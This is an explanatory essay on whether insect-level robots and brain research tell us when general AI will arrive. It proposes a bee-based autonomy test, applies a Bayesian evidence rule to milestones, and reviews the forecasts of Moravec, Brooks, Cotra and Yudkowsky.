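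They first object to the cost. Training a leading language model takes tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a robot then needs further training on examples of physical tasks, which are scarce and expensive to collect. Many of the resulting models are too large to run on a small robot, so the robot depends on a wireless link to a distant computer. A model that makes something up is also more dangerous when it controls a robot, because it can injure someone rather than just mislead a user.

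One explanation for the bee's efficiency is that insect brains have specialised regions. One region processes the pattern of polarised light in the sky, another tracks which way the animal is facing, and the mushroom bodies combine information from the senses and store memories. Each region needs less computation because it is specialised for its kind of information. A transformer starts without this division of labour and has to learn everything from data.

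Supporters of general robot models can answer that built-in structure has a poor record in AI. Simpler methods with more data and computing have repeatedly overtaken systems that researchers designed around their own knowledge, a pattern known as the "bitter lesson". Marshall and Barron accept that this happened but think neuroscientists now know enough about brains to try again. General models also do things that no insect-inspired robot does, such as following spoken instructions and handling many kinds of object. Marshall and Barron acknowledge "striking early advances" in manipulation and the control of humanoid robots.

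The comparison of training times also favors bees less than it seems to. A bee needs twenty minutes of flight because it inherits a brain shaped by 600 million years of evolution, which Marshall and Barron themselves describe as a kind of pre-training. A robot with a finished model can likewise start work at once, because its makers train the model once and then copy it. Marshall and Barron's claim that transformers do no reasoning was debatable in 2024 and is hard to defend in 2026.

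The case for insect-like systems is stronger for small machines. A 50-gram drone can't carry the hardware for a model with billions of parameters, and one that works underground or far from a network can't use a remote computer. A bee's efficiency matters much less for a warehouse robot with a large battery and a good connection. The two approaches are also easy to combine, with a general model choosing the goal and compact insect-like circuits controlling flight and homing.

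### A test for insect-level machines

Marshall and Barron say that a robot's autonomy, unlike its intelligence, is well defined and measurable, but they don't say how to measure it. The tests below are a proposal for one animal, the bee, and use results from insects as pass marks where such results exist. Machines may not use satellite positioning or remote computers in any test that involves moving around.

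| Test | Proposed pass mark | Best result discussed here | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match pictures by category | 60% with four choices and one example of each | 72.8% with five choices | yes, on similar pictures |
| Learn a route | repeat it after four trips | a drone retraced 100 metres after one trip | yes, over short distances |
| Return home | 9 of 10 flights from 1 kilometre away, in wind, after 20 minutes of learning | about 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres | no |
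| Land | 9 of 10 attempts on unfamiliar surfaces, including a swaying one | smooth landings on level ground | partly |
| Cope with injury | move usefully again within minutes of losing a leg | a six-legged robot did so in under two minutes | yes, in the laboratory |
| Solve a new problem | 75% on a first trial of 15 minutes, without practising the solution | none | no |
| Run on little power | all computing on board, on less than a milliwatt | several watts | no |
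| Do all of these | one machine, with no new software between tests | none | no |

Antoine Cully and colleagues published the result for injury in 2015. Before it was damaged, their robot had used simulations to build a collection of thousands of ways to walk. Afterwards it tried a few promising ones until it found one that worked. The collection resembles what an insect inherits and then adapts, so the result should count as a pass.

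An independent group should invent the new puzzle and keep it secret until the day of the test. Köhler's banana problem and the bumblebees' ball problem are both in print, and the banana has been a textbook exercise in AI planning for decades, so a general model's training data may already contain the answers. Bees should be given the new puzzle too, and their score should replace the 75% figure, which comes from a different puzzle. Homing also needs a score from real bees, because the proposed mark of nine flights in ten is a guess until someone releases marked bees at the same site in the same wind.

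A machine that passes one row is insect-level on that task only. Only the last row corresponds to matching the animal, and passes by different machines can't substitute for it. For example, Lee's classifier can't fly, and Bee-Nav can't distinguish a flower from a landscape. Whether a machine meets the power limit should be a separate result, because one that passes every other test on several watts would match a bee's abilities but not its efficiency.

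## Working out what a milestone says about when general AI will arrive

By late 2026, AI models were solving open problems in mathematics, but no machine could do everything a bee does. Anyone who expected machines to match insects before mathematicians had the order wrong. Several well-known forecasts of AGI rely on a similar expected order of milestones, or on a comparison with brains. A rule for how much a milestone should change a forecast makes these forecasts easier to judge.

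### The evidence rule

A milestone is evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that it is more likely to happen if AGI is near than if AGI is far off. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the milestone if AGI is near ÷ chance of it if AGI is far off)

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose you think AGI is as likely to arrive within ten years as later, so your odds are 1 to 1. You also think a robot that can cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen has a 45% chance of appearing within three years if AGI is less than ten years away, and 30% if it is further off. If the robot appears in that time, you multiply your odds by 45/30 and get 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% probability that AGI arrives within the ten years.

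Now suppose you give a complete map of a mouse's brain a 20% chance of appearing in the same three years whether or not AGI is near, because the map depends on microscopes and funding. If the map appears, you multiply your odds by 20/20 and stay at 50%, however hard it was to make.

A milestone's failure to happen is also evidence. If three years pass without a robot cook, you multiply your odds by 55/70, and your probability falls from 50% to 44%. This gives you a way to check your reasoning, because a finished brain map should make you expect AGI sooner only if a delay would have made you expect it later.

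The two chances for a mouse map may differ slightly, because software traces the neurons and better AI would finish the job sooner. But you can test AI software directly, and once you have, you learn almost nothing more about it from the map.

### Moravec's climb from insects to humans

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) scales up from the retina and estimates that matching a human brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). On the same scale, matching a housefly, with its 100,000 neurons, would take 100 MIPS. Moravec thought AI had disappointed people largely because the computing power available to researchers' programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. It then roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

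Getting from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes about 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, computers would reach that speed around 2016, and at one every 18 months, around 2024. Moravec expected home computers to reach it before 2030. In his book *Robot*, published soon afterwards, he described successive robots with the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040.

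His hardware forecast was good. If one instruction counts as one operation, 100 million MIPS is 10^14 FLOP/s, which a $10,000 chip could already perform in 2020. However, robots did not reach the animal levels he forecast. None had the all-round competence of a lizard in 2010 or of a mouse in 2020. AI programs passed the housefly's 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s, and some thirty years later no machine matches a fly across its full range of abilities. Part of the delay may be because few people will pay for an artificial insect, but it still shows that enough hardware doesn't produce the ability by itself.

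Moravec also cited the chess computer Deep Blue to support his estimate. It played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a human, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could use his brain for chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so he could have explained a very different computer speed just as easily.

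Hans Moravec did better at predicting the order in which machines would overtake people. He compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within about fifty years.

AI did become strong at mathematics before physical tasks. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The next month Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, according to the company's *Can language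 models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

Results like this depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. In Anthropic's tests, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller.

Robots trained for manual work are also improving quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. Robots learned from human demonstrations to insert a key and spread peanut butter by sight, tasks he had thought would require a sense of force. Most industrial robots in use are still much less capable. Epoch AI, a research group, left the large majority of them out of its 2026 assessment of autonomous robots because they follow scripts or have human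 operators.

Conversation is the main exception to Moravec's order. He placed social interaction among the abilities machines would match last, but language models could hold fluent conversations well before robots could do housework.

### Brooks and the case for starting with insects

The roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed with Moravec that moving and perceiving are harder than abstract reasoning, but drew a different conclusion about what to build first. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he pointed out that human-level intelligence had evolutionary precursors rather than appearing suddenly. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he noted that evolution had spent about 3.5 billion years on sensing, moving and surviving, and only a few thousand years on expert knowledge. He took this as a sign that the older abilities are the hard part of intelligence.

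Brooks also thought that researchers understood human intelligence too poorly to divide it into the right parts, so he wanted them to build simple but complete creatures that worked in the real world, and to add abilities one layer at a time. Insects encouraged him because, as *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him, an insect can fly and navigate "with just a hundred thousand neurons", so it can't be doing the elaborate mathematics that roboticists used at the time.

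Some models have now solved open mathematical problems without first acquiring an insect's competence. This would be almost impossible if machines needed that competence before they could reason like people, so by the evidence rule these models count heavily against that claim.

The evolutionary argument is weak because evolution had to start with creatures that could feed themselves, and engineers don't. Language models also learn from text written by people with bodies, so they can use the results of that evolutionary history without repeating it. Brooks may still be right that a machine needs experience of acting in the world to do everything a person can. Physical tasks are among what current models do worst, and since AGI doesn't exist yet, nobody has shown that it can be built without that experience.

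### Cotra's forecast from brain computation

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. He expected factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to train the programs first. Training is a much larger part of the problem for modern AI, and Ajeya Cotra centred her 2020 forecast of transformative AI on it. She defined transformative AI as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which is not quite the same as AGI, but people often use her dates for both.

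Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system using 2020 methods, then when a project could afford that much. She based the first estimate on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* gives her figures.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
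| Short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, tasks lasting up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, tasks lasting up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

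She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were much too low. The horizon is how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the system helped. The effect of a change is clear at once in a program that predicts the next word, but might take years to become clear in one that runs a company. The lifetime figure is well above the 10^24 operations of a brain's first 30 years, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

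For the second part, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The resulting probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

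That date now looks much too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra expected effective compute, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she assumed. She took her rate mainly from a study of image classifiers and then lowered it. She had warned that she had done "very little research" on this part.

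A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor requires 11.5 more powers of ten:

at 3.6-fold a year: 11.5 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21 years, or about 2041

at 10.7-fold a year: 11.5 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11 years, or about 2031

Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to larger anchors. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, he got 2030.

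In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she had lowered the threshold to AI that could automate most AI research, because she thought such AI could then develop the remaining abilities quickly. By early 2026 she was basing forecasts on the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by the time they take a human expert.

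The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses the length of coding tasks to estimate how much effective compute is needed. Its forecasts are for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update. An automated coder isn't an AGI, but forecasters can measure progress towards it without knowing anything about brains.

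### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that no forecast of this kind can work. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. We can graph only the first. The power required falls as knowledge improves, while the power available rises, and AGI becomes possible when the two meet. A brain shows at most how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very different from an engineer's.

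He objects to comparing resources by pointing out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. He adds that if enough hardware made it easy to match biology, supercomputers should already have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. The long wait for a machine that matches a housefly supports this point.

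Yudkowsky also quotes Platt's law, the half-joking observation that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's report did in 2020. That pattern is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that any particular forecast is wrong. Some defenders of Cotra's method think the older forecasts look rather good. Yudkowsky says Moravec's 1988 book predicted strong AI for 2010, although other readers say it predicted human-level power in a personal computer for about 2028. If AGI arrives around 2030, either date will have been closer than the common assumption in 1988 that AGI was too remote to think about.

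Cotra had anticipated part of the objection. She argued that by the time a project can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or found a cheaper one. Her estimate would then be a rough upper limit on the arrival date, even if the actual method is quite different. She still treated 2050 as a central guess, because unexpected obstacles could cause delays.

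Yudkowsky replied that an upper limit is useful only if the expensive route works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level of "GPT-4", which didn't exist yet. The models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4, so developers were able to go well past that level without abandoning neural networks. But these models also use methods he had excluded from his prediction, including more computation while answering, so they don't show what scaling alone would have achieved.

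The comparison with 20 watts has also become less convincing, because researchers now have years of data on how AI improves with effective compute. Alexander says most progress since 2020 has come from computation and can still be measured that way, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. According to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

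The corrected model's date of 2030 depends very little on the brain comparison, so it supports that comparison less than it seems to. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, changing the amount required by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about three years. Switching from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one changes the amount by a factor of 100,000 and moves the date by about five years. Many other guesses about the amount required would also have put the date around 2030, which hasn't arrived yet. Yudkowsky seems to be right that the biology adds little, but the rest of the method has worked better than he expected.

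### Whether emulation could come first

A working emulation of a human brain would be a form of AGI if it could learn and ran fast enough. People who take this route seriously therefore have good reason to follow brain maps and fly models, if emulation could realistically arrive before AGI built in other ways.

Collins hoped that an insect emulation would attract funding, and he also thought that insect brains might improve AI directly. He wrote in 2018 that AI systems were "savants", good at single tasks but not at coping with a complicated world. He thought insects' varied abilities could show researchers how to build more flexible systems. He estimated that the fastest supercomputers of 2018 could already run a virtual honeybee, so computing power was not the obstacle.

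His estimate of 25 to 50 years puts the first insect emulation between 2043 and 2068. The Allen Institute's more recent estimate of three to eight years gives 2029 to 2034 for a fruit fly or zebrafish. Schons has suggested the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. These dates require mapping costs to fall faster than they have on average since 1986. A mouse emulation would also need recordings and measurements that nobody yet has even for the worm.

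Most current forecasts for AGI are earlier than those for human brain emulation. AGI would also make emulation easier by proofreading brain maps and designing experiments, though people or robots would still have to slice and photograph the tissue. AGI is therefore more likely to come first, with human emulation some time afterwards. The order could reverse if AI progress stalled for decades while brain research continued.

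Even if AI did have to learn from the brain, general AI might arrive before brain emulation. Researchers emulating a brain have to get every important part right, including parts that matter only to that animal, while AI developers could take one useful principle and ignore the rest. Each step towards an emulation gives AI developers something to try long before the emulation works. Collins also says that engineers could borrow insect circuits without fully understanding them. In one of his examples, a dragonfly circuit that tracks moving targets guided the design of a robot that follows objects.

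The argument depends on emulation research producing ideas that work outside the brain they came from. But researchers could in principle copy a brain by measuring every part accurately, and still understand its methods no better than before. A borrowed circuit also may not work in isolation, because the regions of an insect's brain exchange many signals. Collins hoped that an emulation would help with this problem, since researchers could disable regions one at a time and see which ones depend on each other.

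Neither version of the brain route has led to general AI so far. The basic idea for artificial neural networks came from neurons decades ago, but the models that solve mathematical problems don't depend on a connectome or an emulated insect. Circuits borrowed from insects have mostly helped small robots to see, steer and find their way home. By December 2026 nobody had emulated a whole fly, so the flexible AI that Collins hoped insects would inspire has largely been developed without them.

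### Necessary, sufficient or informative

A milestone is necessary if AGI can't arrive without it, and sufficient if reaching it would by itself bring about AGI. The table shows the results of applying these tests and the evidence rule to the four candidates.

| Milestone | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Informative about the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete map of a brain | almost certainly not | no | hardly at all |
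| Accurate model of a neuron | almost certainly not | no | hardly at all |
| Better estimate of the brain's computation or information | no | no | slightly, for forecasts based on brains |
| Machine that matches an insect on one task | no | no | hardly at all |
| Machine that matches an insect on every task | not for reasoning; undecided for physical work | no | somewhat |

Brain maps and neuron models matter much more for emulation, which needs both, than for other routes to AGI. Forty years of work on the roundworm C. elegans, whose nervous system has been mapped, have shown that they aren't sufficient even for emulation. A finished map of the mouse brain would be a good reason to expect a mouse emulation sooner, but it should change a forecast of AGI much less.

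A better estimate of the brain's computation could settle some arguments about hardware, but at recent growth rates even a thousandfold increase in the estimate would make the date in a forecast like Cotra's only about three years later. Information estimates matter even less to these forecasts, apart from the genome anchor, which had a weight of 10%.

A machine with a bee's whole range of abilities would be the most informative of the four milestones, because it would have to handle unfamiliar problems, injury and bad weather without new software, and current AI is weak at this kind of physical robustness. Its value as evidence would depend heavily on how it worked. A team could build an artificial bee from specialised circuits whether AGI was near or far off, so doing that should hardly change a forecast. If a general model learned to control the same body without special training for each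 task, that would be much stronger evidence that AGI was near, because it would remove one of the clearest remaining gaps between such models and people.
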